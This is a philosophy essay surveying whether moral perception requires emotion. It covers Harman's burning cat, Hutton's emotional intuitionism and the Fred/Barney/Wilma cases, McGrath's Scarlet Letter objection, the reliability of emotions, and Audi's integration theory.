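# Moral perception without emotion

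## What moral perception is and what is claimed for emotion

Moral perception is perceptual awareness of a moral property, such as the wrongness of an act or the injustice of a distribution. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has such awareness and, if so, what it consists of. Some describe it as a trained kind of seeing or hearing that an observer can do without feeling any emotion at the time. Others hold that we can perceive value only through emotion, where value includes moral properties and others such as danger and offensiveness. On that view, someone who feels nothing may be able to work out that an act is wrong but cannot perceive that it is.

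The usual example comes from Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*. You come round a corner and see some young hoodlums dousing a cat in gasoline and setting it on fire. You don't need to figure anything out, Harman wrote; "you can see that it is wrong." Hardly anyone disputes that you see an act which is in fact wrong, but seeing that takes no moral capacity. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, points out that a dog can do it, and that you can see a wrong deed without seeing its wrongness, just as you can see a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty. The dispute is over whether the wrongness is part of what you are aware of when you look, or whether you see a cat and flames and supply the verdict yourself.

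Harman accepted that people perceive wrongness, in a sense. He argued that all observation depends on what the observer already believes. To see children burning a cat, you must know something about children, cats and gasoline, and a person with a moral outlook will see wrongness in the same way. But he doubted that seeing wrongness provides evidence for moral claims in the way that observation provides evidence in physics. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why the physicist had that thought, it is reasonable to assume that a proton really went by. To explain why you thought the burning wrong, it seems enough to assume that you saw it and that your upbringing gave you a certain moral sensibility, whether or not it was actually wrong. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, reads Harman as allowing that there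 are moral experiences while denying that morality has the observational support that physics has.

Erich Jones, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, sets out some of the philosopher Justin McBrayer's replies to Harman's worry. If wrongness is a natural property, we can be in causal contact with it as we are with chairs and cars. If it is a further property that cannot vary unless an act's natural features vary, then seeing those features still connects us to it non-accidentally. The second reply seems to me to answer only part of the worry, since an upbringing could train people to respond to the wrong features.

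Either way, the doubt favours neither side in the dispute over emotion, because if your visual experience of the burning cat can be explained without appeal to actual wrongness, so can your horror at it.

### Base properties, content and feeling

A wrong act is always wrong because of some other feature it has, such as being a lie or causing an animal pain for fun. Philosophers call the non-moral features that make an act right or wrong its base properties. Suppose you watch someone slash the tyres of another person's car. You can see the slashing, but you may know that the car is someone else's only because you learned it earlier. Audi holds that to see the wrong, you also need some grasp of what it is to destroy another person's property. So even Audi, a firm defender of moral perception, thinks that we perceive wrongness by perceiving base properties, with the help of background understanding.

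A belief is non-inferential when it does not rest on other beliefs as its premises. Speed is a poor test of this, because people can apply a familiar rule in an instant. For Audi, directness concerns what the belief rests on, so a non-inferential belief can arise through any causal process, including one with intermediate steps in the brain. This distinction matters for much of the later argument, because a quick verdict that someone cannot explain might be a perception or might be an inference from principles the person cannot put into words.

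The content of a perceptual experience is how it represents the world. An experience of a lemon as yellow is correct if the lemon is yellow and incorrect if the lemon is green but looks yellow under odd lighting. Philosophers generally agree that visual content includes low-level properties such as colour, shape, depth and motion. They disagree about high-level properties, such as being a pine tree or being the cause of a collision. A forester and a novice looking at the same pine may see the same greens and outline. The forester's experience may also represent the tree as a pine, or the forester may only be faster to judge that it is one. Wrongness, if anyone can see it, is a high-level property, and Jones remarks that it would be awkward to claim that vision represents wrongness but cannot represent pine trees.

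McGrath thinks we could have moral experiences even if that concession is made. You might see a frustrated parent strike a child in a parking lot, and the act might look cruel to you. Cruelty might still be represented first in your judgement, which the visual experience only triggers. This notion of moral experience is looser than perceptual awareness of a moral property, so it is easier to defend.

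"Feeling" can also refer to phenomenal states, affective states or emotions. A state is phenomenal if there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing yellow is phenomenal and need not be emotional. Affective states are felt states that are positive or negative, including moods and simple attraction or aversion as well as emotions. An emotion such as indignation is an affective state directed at something. Audi writes that moral perception involves a phenomenal sense of the act's moral character which "may (but need not)" be in some way emotional. This sense might be revulsion, as when we see a man deliberately spill hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him, or only a felt lack of fit, as when we see boys and girls with the same infection get unequal shares of medicine. One could object that a felt lack of fit is already a mild aversion. Anyone who claims to have found moral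 perception without emotion should therefore say whether the observer felt nothing positive or negative, or merely had no full-blown emotion.

### Why anyone wants moral perception

Someone asked how they know that burning the cat is wrong may cite a principle, such as that it is wrong to cause needless suffering. If asked how they know that, they need another principle or some other reason. The chain of reasons can go on forever, loop back on itself, or stop at something that needs no further support. Traditionally, it stopped at a self-evident principle that we grasp by reason alone. With moral perception, the belief that this act is wrong would instead rest on an experience, just as the belief that there is a cat on the mat does. Jones adds that we would then not need a special moral faculty, and that moral perception would explain how people who have never thought about trolley problems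 can know so much about right and wrong. We could also learn from particular events. In McGrath's example, a person who had thought a type of behaviour unobjectionable comes to know that it is wrong by witnessing an instance of it.

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton (2022) uses "moral experience" for whatever mental state our non-inferential moral beliefs are based on when we form them through experience. Perceptual intuitionism is the view that this state is a perceptual experience with moral content, while emotional intuitionism, which Hutton defends, is the view that it is an emotion.

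### Emotion as perception of value

The perceptual theory of emotion explains how an emotion could lead you to a moral judgment without inference from a moral premise. Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, imagines you watching someone harshly punish a toddler who has accidentally dropped an ice cream. You become indignant, step in and protest. On Döring's account, your indignation represents the punishment as unjust. While you feel it, the punishment seems unjust to you, much as a cat seems to be on the mat when you see it there. If you take this appearance at face value, you judge that the punishment is unjust without needing a premise about how people should treat toddlers.

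Döring's main argument for treating emotions as perceptions rather than beliefs is that both emotions and perceptions can conflict with what we believe without our contradicting ourselves. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Fiona, a character Döring borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, has studied frogs carefully and knows they are harmless, but still sees them as dangerous. If her fear were simply the belief that frogs are dangerous, she would hold two contradictory beliefs. It is more natural to say that frogs appear dangerous to her and that she does not accept the appearance.

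Milona, in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, defines the general perceptual theory of emotion as the view that emotional experiences essentially involve affective representations of value which are not beliefs. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni offer a rival account, on which the evaluation lies in the attitude. They think that to fear a dog is to take it as dangerous, by experiencing one's body as ready to escape or fend it off, and that danger need not be part of what the fear represents. They still count fear as a way of experiencing value, so the difference matters less for moral perception than for the theory of emotion.

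The theory that every emotion is a perception of value does not imply that only emotions give us perceptual access to value. Naar (2023), in *Emotions and the Action Analogy*, reports that advocates commonly go further than the theory requires. They hold that fear gives us a representation of danger we could not get from anywhere else, as visual experience does for blue, and that a creature without emotions would be blind to important aspects of the world. Naar also notes that the theory is strictly compatible with denying that emotion is our most fundamental access to value.

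Döring's examples differ on whether you can evaluate something without feeling the corresponding emotion. In one, you and a friend are at the zoo, and you both evaluate the gorilla as dangerous. Your friend is terrified, but you are calm because you believe the animal is safely behind bars. Then you notice that the cage door is open, and you feel the danger too. Döring thinks the content of your evaluation has changed, but grants that you were already evaluating the gorilla as dangerous when you were calm. Döring is stricter about amusement. A friend who does not find someone's behaviour funny might guess from your description that it is, but on Döring's view that friend is not in a position to call it amusing. Wrongness looks closer to danger, since people often infer that acts are wrong and no one finds it odd. This shows that calm moral *judgement* is possible, but leaves open whether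 calm moral perception is.

### Four readings of the claim

"Emotion is the only perceptual access to value" can mean several things, and some people who sound as if they hold it turn out to hold something weaker. Four claims are worth separating:

1. The identity claim: every perceptual awareness of value consists of an emotion.
2. The dependence claim: every perceptual awareness of value results from an emotion present at the time.
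3. The developmental claim: only a being with a history of emotion can acquire the ability to perceive value.
4. The privilege claim: emotion, or affect more broadly, is the best or most direct access to value, though not the only one.

These claims are about how we come to know that something is wrong, and they leave open what wrongness is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains, one can think that emotions are central to moral justification without thinking that moral judgements consist of emotions or that moral facts depend on our emotional responses.

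If the identity claim is true, your horror at the burning cat is your perception of its wrongness, and there is no further experience to look for. If the dependence claim is true, the horror comes first and alters what you see. That would be cognitive penetration, in which a perceiver's beliefs, desires or emotions change what a perceptual experience represents. In the philosopher Susanna Siegel's standard illustration, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes his face look angry to her when they meet. Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, takes seriously the hypothesis that emotions produce perceptual experiences of moral properties in this way. Even if some such experiences exist, that would not establish the dependence claim, which says that all moral perception works like this.

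One clear case of someone perceiving wrongness without any emotion would refute both the identity claim and the dependence claim. Hutton concedes that such a case would show emotional intuitionism to be incorrect or at least incomplete. But a clear case is hard to establish, because critics can object that the observer was applying a rule very quickly rather than perceiving the wrongness, or had a faint emotion that escaped notice. Both claims would also be refuted if observers do feel an emotion, but only after they become aware of the wrongness and as a reaction to it. If the emotion instead comes first and causes a separate perceptual experience, that counts against the identity claim but not the dependence claim. Finding that people usually feel something when they witness a wrong does little to decide between these accounts, because they all predict it.

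The same clear case would not refute the developmental claim, because an experienced observer who now sees cruelty and feels nothing may have learned to see it through years of pity and anger. There is some reason to think that humans do learn this way. McGrath suggests that moral education trains and extends a basic reaction that something is "off", and cites research in which infants as young as fifteen months show surprise at situations that are in some way normatively amiss. But the developmental claim is about what is possible, and evidence of how people usually learn does not show that there is no other way. Only a being that has never had emotions and still perceives value would refute it. An adult who loses the capacity for emotion through brain injury is not a test, because that person had emotions before the injury. People whose emotions have been reduced since childhood come closer,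 but they still have some emotion. A machine without emotions that could perceive wrongness would refute the claim as stated, though someone could then defend a version restricted to humans.

The privilege claim allows that some people may perceive wrongness without feeling anything, so finding such a person would not count against it. McGrath defends a version of the claim by analogy with the senses. You can tell that a pretzel is salty by looking at it, yet taste is the sense "made for" saltiness. Similarly, McGrath argues, people can make justified moral judgements while feeling nothing, and affect can still be the privileged route. She supports this by comparing two women. Mary, in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, has learned everything that books can teach about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Maria von Herbert, who corresponded with Kant, wrote to him of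 a vast emptiness in which nothing attracted her. McGrath stipulates that Maria understands what morality requires and why. Maria still seems to be missing something about value, as Mary is missing something about red.

How the privilege claim could be refuted depends on what "best" means. If it means most accurate, experiments could refute the claim by showing that unfeeling observers detect wrongs at least as well as everyone else. That result would not refute McGrath's version, on which affect would be the privileged route even if it systematically misled us, just as colour experience would still be colour experience if it got all the colours wrong. The better objection is that Maria misses nothing about wrongness itself and lacks only the motivation to act on what she knows. McGrath admits that the comparison between Maria and Mary is imperfect here. Mary's experiences plainly lack colour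 content before she sees her first tomato, but it is far from obvious that what Maria's experiences lack is moral content.

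## The case that moral experience consists of emotion

Hutton argues for emotional intuitionism in a conditional form: if there are moral experiences, they consist of emotions. A rationalist, who thinks that moral knowledge rests on reason alone, can accept this and deny that moral experiences exist. Hutton assumes that emotions are not beliefs but otherwise stays neutral about what they are.

This condition makes Harman's burning cat a poor main example, because you already believe that torturing animals is wrong and may have just applied that belief very fast. Hutton looks for experiences that overturn someone's earlier beliefs, since it is hard to see how anyone could infer a new belief from old ones that conflict with it.

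### Fred, Barney and Wilma

The main example comes from a 1983 paper by the philosopher Richard Werner. In it, Fred is a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how much good and harm they produce. He knows from the literature the objection that utilitarianism would approve of slavery if the benefits were large enough. He thinks that slavery cannot be justified in most actual societies, and that in the few where it could be, the good would outweigh the harm. Then he watches "Roots", a 1977 television series about slavery, and gives up utilitarianism because it is now obvious to him that slavery is wrong.

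Hutton doubts that Fred inferred this, because Fred had already worked out what his principles implied about slavery and was content with it. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon has suggested that someone like Fred must already have held anti-utilitarian principles unconsciously, so the series only revealed a contradiction. Hutton finds this uncharitable, since it would mean that everyone who abandons an ethical view held contradictory beliefs beforehand. It is also unlikely that the series reminded Fred of an abstract principle he had overlooked, because he had thought so much about his principles.

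We naturally imagine Fred squirming in his seat, horrified and perhaps in tears. Hutton changes the case twice to test whether these feelings matter.

Barney starts with the same beliefs as Fred but lacks emotional empathy. He can work out what others think and feel, but he does not respond with matching feelings. He watches the whole series, understands the characters' motives and suffering, and feels nothing. Hutton thinks it highly unlikely that Barney would come to believe that slavery is always wrong. Barney might learn something about the inner lives of enslaved people and change his mind about reparations by applying principles he already holds, but that would be an ordinary inference from new facts.

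Wilma also starts with Fred's beliefs, and she has ordinary emotions. Instead of watching the series, she reads the novel on which it was based. She feels what Fred felt and comes to the same conclusion, but all she sees is words on a page. (If it bothers you that Fred sees only actors, Hutton invites you to replace him with an eighteenth-century follower of Bentham who witnesses slavery in person.)

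Hutton draws three observations from these cases:

1. The moral experience coincides with an emotional reaction.
2. If we remove the emotion and keep the perception, the moral experience disappears.
3. If we keep the emotion and remove the perception of the subject matter, the moral experience remains.

Hutton finds the same pattern in a case from the philosopher David McNaughton. Pius condemns all unmarried couples who live together. He gets to know and admire the couple next door, then learns that they are unmarried because one of them cannot get a divorce. He finds he can no longer disapprove. Benedict has the same principles and neighbours. The couple seem all right to him, but he forms no bond with them, and Hutton expects him to decide that they are living in sin. Hutton thinks Pius would still have changed his mind if he had known the couple only by letter but had grown just as fond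 of them.

### Why emotion and not perception

Emotional intuitionism easily explains the observations, because if the moral experience is the emotion, neither can occur without the other. Perceptual intuitionists need a longer explanation, which Hutton supplies for them. Fred sees slavery depicted and is horrified, and his horror causes a further perceptual experience in which slavery looks wrong. Barney feels no horror, so he never has that further experience. Wilma imagines the scenes, feels horror, and then somehow perceives slavery as wrong. This explanation uses the dependence claim to defend the perceptual view, but Hutton prefers the emotional explanation as simpler, less redundant and more plausible.

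The emotional explanation is simpler because both explanations include the emotion, but only the perceptual one adds a mechanism by which the emotion produces a moral perception. That perception is also redundant, because Fred's horror already represents the scene as bad in some way, and there is good evidence that people form evaluative beliefs by consulting their emotions. The emotional explanation is also more plausible, because we know that people react emotionally to what they see and read, whereas in 2022 Hutton found no evidence that emotions can produce perceptions with moral content.

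Wilma's case makes the plausibility problem worse. You cannot see something as a pine tree without seeing its shape and colour, and it is hard to understand how Wilma could perceive an act as wrong without seeing or hearing it. Perhaps she perceives it in her mind's eye. Hutton tries to make this work by adapting the philosopher Jennifer Church's idea that we perceive an action as obligatory when we can imagine no morally acceptable way of going on without it. But what Wilma finds morally acceptable depends on her principles, which are still utilitarian. She can imagine a world where drugs spare slaves all pain and their labour greatly benefits society, and her principles permit slavery there, so her imagination would not change her views. Her imagination also cannot be drawing on similar wrongs she perceived in the past, because novels can change our minds about things we have never witnessed.

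Another rival view is that Fred's belief rests on perception of ordinary non-moral facts, and his emotions only draw his attention to them. Hutton accepts that this sometimes happens, for instance when a wildfire makes someone notice the suffering that climate change causes. But Fred had already taken the suffering of slaves into account. One might answer that "Roots" taught him that their suffering was much worse than he had supposed. If so, he should have given it more weight in his calculation, but he gave up calculating instead.

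### Does Barney's case beg the question?

Hutton stipulates only that Barney lacks feeling, and predicts that he will keep his old view. Hutton supports this prediction with clinical work suggesting that people with this deficit struggle to make moral judgements when they have no rule to apply. If Hutton had also stipulated that Barney keeps his old view, the second observation would be worthless as evidence.

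Even if the prediction is right, it concerns what Barney believes, whereas the second observation concerns what he experiences. People do not always believe their experiences, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows. Barney might likewise see slavery as wrong but dismiss the appearance because his theory implies that slavery is sometimes right. Hutton first says only that, without the emotion, we lose any motivation for thinking that a moral experience occurs, which seems fair. The case does not establish the stronger claim that the experience disappears.

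Barney also differs from Fred in more than what he feels that evening, since he has never had normal emotional empathy. If the developmental claim is true, he may never have acquired moral perception. He would then watch "Roots" exactly as Hutton predicts, even if people who have acquired moral perception can use it without feeling anything. The developmental claim therefore explains Barney as well as the identity claim does. To decide between the two claims, we would need someone with Fred's emotional history whose feelings were blocked for a single evening, perhaps by a drug. Hutton gives Barney a lasting deficit because it is hard to believe that anyone else could watch scenes of rape and mutilation unmoved.

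So the argument does not beg the question against an undecided reader who finds the prediction about Barney likely. But someone who already accepts emotion-free moral perception can agree about Barney and still expect the drugged Fred to change his mind, and none of the three observations counts against that expectation.

### Conversions and everyday recognition

Most moral recognition, unlike Fred's, fits what you already believe. If you see someone push to the front of a queue and think it unfair, you would have said the same about queue-jumping the day before. Strong emotion might be necessary for giving up a considered theory but not for noticing an ordinary wrong.

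Hutton chooses unusual cases because, when a verdict agrees with what a person already believed, a critic can always say that the person inferred it. Everyday recognition therefore gives no secure examples of moral experience. But everyday verdicts may still be perceptions, and studying conversions will not settle whether they are. Hutton's own everyday example is a teacher who spots rudeness without feeling anything. Hutton argues that the teacher may have emotions he does not notice or may be making inferences he cannot articulate. Both explanations are possible, but the cases of Fred, Barney and Wilma do not make them more likely than perception without emotion.

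There is also a mismatch between what Fred feels and what he comes to believe. Before he watched "Roots", he already thought that slavery was unjustified in most actual societies, presumably including the one in the series. His horror at the slavery it shows therefore agrees with his earlier view. He changes his mind only about the rare cases in which slavery would do more good than harm, and the series does not show one of those. His horror could be the basis of his new belief only if it presented slavery as wrong whatever its consequences. Otherwise Fred has to generalise from what he feels about these scenes, which is a kind of inference. Pius has a similar problem. His admiration for his neighbours represents them as excellent people, but it does not represent living together unmarried as permissible. He seems to need a further thought, such as that people like this would not live in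 sin. Perceptual intuitionists face the same difficulty, because nobody can see every possible case of slavery.

A real case avoids much of this trouble. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, discusses Tolstoy's account of an execution he saw in Paris. The young Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress, which allowed capital punishment when it helped society develop. When he saw the heads come off and heard them thump into the box, he realised that no theory of progress could justify what he was seeing. His new belief was about the act in front of him, and it contradicted what his theory implied about such acts. He already knew that guillotines separate heads from bodies, and a friend who pointed this out would not have given him a good objection to his theory. Hutton concludes that something with moral content must have changed Tolstoy's mind,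 and suggests that it was his horror and repugnance.

We have only Tolstoy's word for this, published in 1882 in a book about how he had lost his earlier convictions. It is also unclear from the passage whether his horror was the moral experience or caused it. In the 2024 paper on emotion-enriched perception, Hutton uses the same execution to illustrate the second possibility, in which the horror changes what Tolstoy sees and hears, so that the beheading looks and sounds forbidden.

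We have to use Hutton's three grounds to choose between these accounts, and the 2024 paper weakens two of them. Hutton still thinks that emotional intuitionism is the simpler view, but adds that we should not give arguments from simplicity too much weight, since complex interactions between different processes are probably everywhere in the brain. Hutton also cites considerable evidence that emotions change how things look to us. Some psychologists reply that the emotions in these experiments may only have redirected people's attention, and Hutton treats the effect as a promising hypothesis rather than an established fact. This evidence does not show that an emotion can make an act look *wrong*, but it makes the perceptual explanation less speculative than it appeared in 2022.

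### The Scarlet Letter objection

McGrath uses a parallel argument about colour to challenge Hutton's inference from Wilma's case to a conclusion about moral experience in general. Alice watches a film of *The Scarlet Letter* and comes to believe that Hester, the heroine, is wearing a scarlet letter. Betty forms the same belief by reading the novel. Betty has not seen anything scarlet, so her new belief about colour does not rest on a perceptual experience of colour. If we reasoned about Betty as Hutton reasons about Wilma, we would conclude that colour experiences are not perceptual experiences, which is absurd.

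McGrath traces the mistake to Hutton's definition of moral experience by its role as the basis of moral beliefs. Calling a belief moral doesn't tell us where it came from, only what it is about. You can believe that a friend is wearing a blue shirt because you see it or because the friend texted you to say so. Likewise, different moral beliefs might rest on different kinds of state. McGrath is willing to grant that emotion explains the difference between Fred and Barney, but she thinks nothing follows from this about what moral experiences are.

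Hutton could answer McGrath in at least two ways, both reconstructed here from the 2022 paper rather than taken from a published reply. First, Betty and Wilma form their beliefs differently. Betty reads in the novel that the letter is scarlet and believes it. Wilma cannot have acquired her new belief that way. Even if the novel she read does state somewhere that slavery is always wrong, she had met that opinion many times before and had an answer to it. Something other than the text must have supplied the moral verdict, and her emotion is the obvious candidate. Second, a reader who has never seen red will not learn what it looks like from *The Scarlet Letter*. If reading gives Wilma the same moral experience that Fred had, then moral experience does not depend on the senses in the way colour experience does.

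This answer shows that Betty is a poor match for Wilma. It gives us good reason to think that Wilma's belief rests on her emotion, and so that emotion is one kind of moral experience. But it doesn't show that Fred's belief rests on the same kind of state. Hutton would say that it is simpler to give Wilma and Fred the same explanation, but the same is true of Alice and Betty, and there the shared explanation would be false. We should expect a common explanation only if we have independent reason to think that watching and reading affect people in the same way.

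The second possible answer is that "moral experience" is a technical term and Hutton is free to define it. He could drop the term and say only that when an experience overturns someone's moral outlook, the new belief rests on an emotion. McGrath's objection does not apply to that claim. But the claim is much weaker than the identity claim, because it allows that people whose outlook is not changing can perceive wrongness. It is therefore compatible with the case for moral perception as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, which is that sensory experience justifies *some* moral beliefs without inference. A perceptual intuitionist who holds only that can accept Hutton's account of Fred, Tolstoy and Wilma and still be right about the queue.

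### What other defenders add

Because Hutton is neutral about the nature of emotion, the 2022 argument does not explain why an emotion would be a good basis for a belief and not merely a cause of one. A blow to the head might also have made Fred give up utilitarianism. Döring's account of indignation as an appearance of injustice does explain this, because we can take an appearance at face value. The philosopher Christine Tappolet goes further and holds that emotions literally are perceptions. On that view, the contrast between emotional and perceptual intuitionism has to be restated, and Hutton suggests contrasting emotions with *non-emotional* perceptions. Hutton thinks emotions differ too much from seeing and hearing for Tappolet's view to be plausible, but the argument does not depend on rejecting it.

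McGrath writes that Mark Johnston, another philosopher in this tradition, would call the felt pull and repulsion of things that matter "evaluative experience", and that someone who is not affectively engaged could be "blind" to it. This blindness need not show in a person's verdicts. Barney reaches the wrong conclusion about slavery, but Maria von Herbert understood what morality required even though she felt that nothing attracted her. If Maria is blind to value in Johnston's sense, we cannot test for the blindness just by asking people which acts are wrong, which is the test used in Hutton's cases.

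Milona (2016), in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, defends a much broader claim than Hutton's, namely that all substantive knowledge of value depends on emotion, just as all knowledge of the physical world depends on perception. ("Substantive" excludes conceptual truths, such as that two situations cannot differ in value without differing in some other way.) The emotion need not be present when the judgement is made. Milona imagines a man walking on a bike path who gets angry when a passing cyclist shouts at him to move. He at once judges his anger mistaken, because the cyclist was looking out for people's safety and that is a good thing to do. On Milona's account, the man's principle about safety is itself a generalisation from past feelings, even though he seems to be using reason to overrule emotion. We similarly correct a glimpse of a purple strawberry by remembering that strawberries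 are red.

Milona's view also allows for wrongs that arouse little feeling. The philosopher András Szigeti points out that people who each contribute a little to pollution tend to feel no guilt, although we can judge that what they do is wrong. He concludes that we have some way of learning about value besides emotion. Milona replies that we know about protons through perception even though nobody perceives them. Perhaps our emotions mostly represent what is good or bad for ourselves and for people whose point of view we can take. We could then combine what we learn from them about welfare with a conceptual truth, proposed by Philippa Foot, that morality gives us strong reasons to promote human flourishing unselfishly. Milona admits that the details of how we do this are still missing.

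If so, emotions do not represent wrongness, although we could not know about wrongness without them. This is a problem for Hutton, who calls moral perception redundant because the emotion already contains the moral verdict. If Fred's horror represents only terrible harm to people he has come to care about, something else has to supply the thought that slavery is wrong, and that could be an inference or a perception. Milona offers this limit on what emotions represent as one option among several, and other defenders of the same general view, including Döring, would reject it.

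### Unreliable emotions

Even if moral experiences are emotions, we may learn little from them, because emotions are often wrong. Someone who grows up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when two men kiss in public. People made irritable by a hangover or a neighbour's lawnmower can take offence at harmless remarks. Hutton reports Tappolet's solution that a moral belief based on emotion is knowledge if it is true and there are no defeaters (signs that one should withhold judgement), even if the emotion comes from an unreliable source. In *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, Hutton (2025) accepts that knowledge requires a reliable way of forming beliefs, but argues that people with unreliable emotions can have one.

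Hutton introduces the idea with an example about eyesight. Amina and Saira both see correctly 99 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent of the time at night. Over 1,000 visual experiences, half of them at night, Amina believes everything she sees and is right 745 times. Saira withholds judgement at night, so she forms only 500 beliefs, but 495 of them are true. This makes her 99 per cent reliable, although her eyesight is no better than Amina's.

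Emotions come with warning signs too, such as embarrassment at one's own indignation. Suppose that 800 of Amina's 1,000 ethical emotions fit their objects and 200 do not. She has a negative feeling about 200 of the 1,000 emotions, and 160 of those 200 are mistaken. If she withholds judgement whenever she gets this warning, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, and her reliability rises from 80 to 95 per cent. If she also heeds feelings of doubt, which are equally accurate and partly overlap with the first warnings, it rises to 98.9 per cent. Hutton adds other signs, including moods that make no sense to the person in them, conflicts with existing beliefs, and the reactions of other people.

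Heeding the warnings makes Amina more reliable only if they fall disproportionately on mistaken emotions. If her 200 feelings of embarrassment were spread evenly, 160 on fitting emotions and 40 on mistaken ones, her reliability would stay at exactly 80 per cent. Hutton says there is no reason to expect our feelings about our emotions to be less accurate than the emotions themselves. That seems reasonable for errors caused by a passing mood but doubtful for errors caused by upbringing, because a person who learned to be indignant at gay couples probably did not learn to be embarrassed about it. The figure of 98.9 per cent also assumes that doubt catches four fifths of the errors that embarrassment missed, although the same upbringing may have prevented both. Friends raised in the same town may not help to catch these errors either. Hutton accepts that people with severe and wide-ranging biases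 cannot gain ethical knowledge from their emotions, however attentive they are.

The 2025 paper also distinguishes a modest and an ambitious form of moral empiricism, the view that we can gain ethical knowledge through emotional experience. In the ambitious form, all ethical knowledge ultimately rests on emotion. People start with somewhat unreliable beliefs based on what they feel, then use these to filter out some later emotions and arrive at better beliefs. In the modest form, emotion is one of several routes to non-inferential ethical knowledge, and rational intuition might be another. The identity claim is compatible with both forms, since rational intuition is not a perceptual experience. But Hutton's defence against the charge of unreliability needs only the modest form, and would work equally well if some people could also perceive wrongness without emotion.

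Hutton concedes that a compelling argument for act-utilitarianism, the view that we should judge each act by its consequences alone, would probably show that everyone's ethical emotions are misleading beyond repair. A utilitarian will say that Fred's emotions misled him in this way when he gave up a true theory after watching a television series. If so, the three observations would still hold, because they concern the basis for Fred's new belief, not its truth. But Fred would know less after his moral experience than he did before it.

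## Audi's account of seeing injustice without needing emotion

Hutton's cases leave open whether someone could see an ordinary wrong, such as queue-jumping, without having an emotion. Robert Audi thinks they could, and has gone further than anyone else in explaining how. Cowan's (2014) review describes Audi's 2013 book *Moral Perception* as the first on the subject. The 2015 paper *Moral Perception Defended* extends the book's theory and answers critics. Audi allows that moral perception often involves emotion. He holds that it always involves a felt sense of the act's moral character, but that this sense may or may not be emotional. Most objections to the theory depend on what this felt sense is.

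### Seeing one thing by seeing another

Audi starts by comparing perception with action. You greet a friend by raising your hand, but you don't raise your hand by doing anything else, so raising it is a basic action for you. Muscles in your arm contract, but most people can contract them only by moving the hand, so they don't move the hand by contracting them. Seeing has a similar structure. You see a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its foliage, and you don't see these by seeing anything else. Light has to reach your eyes, but you don't see the tree by seeing the light arrive. What counts as basic can differ between species, between individuals and over time.

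Audi calls properties like colour, shape and motion *perceptual*. A property is *perceptible* if we can be perceptually aware of it, even if only by perceiving something else. All perceptual properties are therefore perceptible, but Audi thinks that wrongness and injustice are perceptible without being perceptual. In the tyre-slashing case, you see the knife go in, thereby see one person destroying another's property, and thereby see a wrong. Audi doesn't think that every kind of wrong is perceptible in this way. He compares this limit to heat, which we can feel only within a certain range, and gives plagiarism as a possible exception.

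The comparison with greeting makes it less mysterious that we could see one thing by seeing another, but it does not show which things we can see this way. By raising your hand you may also frighten a bird behind you, and you did frighten it even if you never notice. Seeing seems more limited than doing, so we need some further reason to think that we can see wrongness by seeing something else.

### The larger box

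In Audi's main example, needy families are queueing for food, with one box for each family. One family is smaller than the others and gets a larger box. If you see the injustice, your experience has several elements:

1. **Perceptual properties.** You see the sizes of the boxes, the number of people in each family, and someone handing the boxes over.
2. **The base property.** By seeing these things you see the distributor giving more to one family than to others who are just as needy. This is what makes the distribution unjust.
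3. **Background understanding.** You know that the boxes contain food and that each family is supposed to get one, and you have some idea of why it matters who gets how much.
4. **A sense of injustice.** The distribution strikes you as unjust, or at least as not fitting the families' needs.
5. **A felt connection.** You experience the misfit as belonging to the unequal handout, and not to the heat or the noise.
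6. **A disposition to believe.** You are inclined to think that the distribution is wrong *because* it gives more to one family. You may or may not go on to form this belief.

A dog could see the boxes and the people, but on Audi's view it would lack the sense of injustice and the felt connection between that sense and the handout. Audi calls his account an integration theory because the sense of injustice has to fuse with the ordinary perception that prompts it. He compares a moral perceiver to a person who hears a melody in the wind howling through open drainpipes. That person senses musically with the same ears as everyone else, and a moral perceiver likewise senses morally without a special moral organ.

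None of these elements is a premise. You may well accept the principle that equal needs call for equal shares, but that does not mean you reasoned from it. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen suspects that people in such cases still make a tacit inference. Audi replies that perception can lead us directly to a belief we might otherwise have reached in several steps.

On Audi's account, you don't even need the concept of injustice to see an injustice. A very young child can see an approaching dog as dangerous, and back away, without thinking of danger as the possibility of harm. Audi suggests that a child could similarly be disturbed by an unfair distribution of medicine before being able to think of it as unfair. Adults can also be slow to apply concepts they have. If you see a domineering man squeeze a smaller man's hand until it reddens, you may realize only later that you witnessed an intimidation,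 though a more alert observer would have seen it at the time.

The food-box example is awkward because you can't simply see the base property, that the families are equally needy. The small family may also be collecting for a sick neighbour, in which case there was no injustice and you only seemed to see one. Audi accepts that such errors can happen, as when two friends stage a vigorous exchange that onlookers mistake for intimidation. The possibility of error is no objection, since we also misperceive colours and shapes. But it shows how much of the ground of the injustice you have to supply from what you already know.

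Monti (2026), in *Dalla percezione al giudizio*, makes a related point using an example from Audi's most recent book on ethics. You see a violent punch to the stomach, which may be an assault or part of a fight that both men agreed to. Monti thinks we can tell which only by interpreting the punch in light of shared social practices, and that Audi plays down this social element. The complaint seems only partly fair. In the 2015 paper, Audi discusses an insult to a friend that you can hear as an insult only if you know the culture's conventions. He thinks this knowledge makes you sensitive to the insult without serving as a premise, much as learning a language lets you hear words in a stream of sound. But he does not give us a way to tell when social knowledge is working like this and when we are drawing a conclusion from it.

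### If injustice causes nothing

In *Moral perception and moral knowledge*, Audi (2010) himself raises the causal objection to moral perception by asking how we can perceive injustice if it is not a causal property. To see a cup, you have to be affected by it. If your experience would have been the same without the cup, you were not seeing it. Injustice does not reflect light as a cup does, so it is hard to see how it could affect anybody's eyes.

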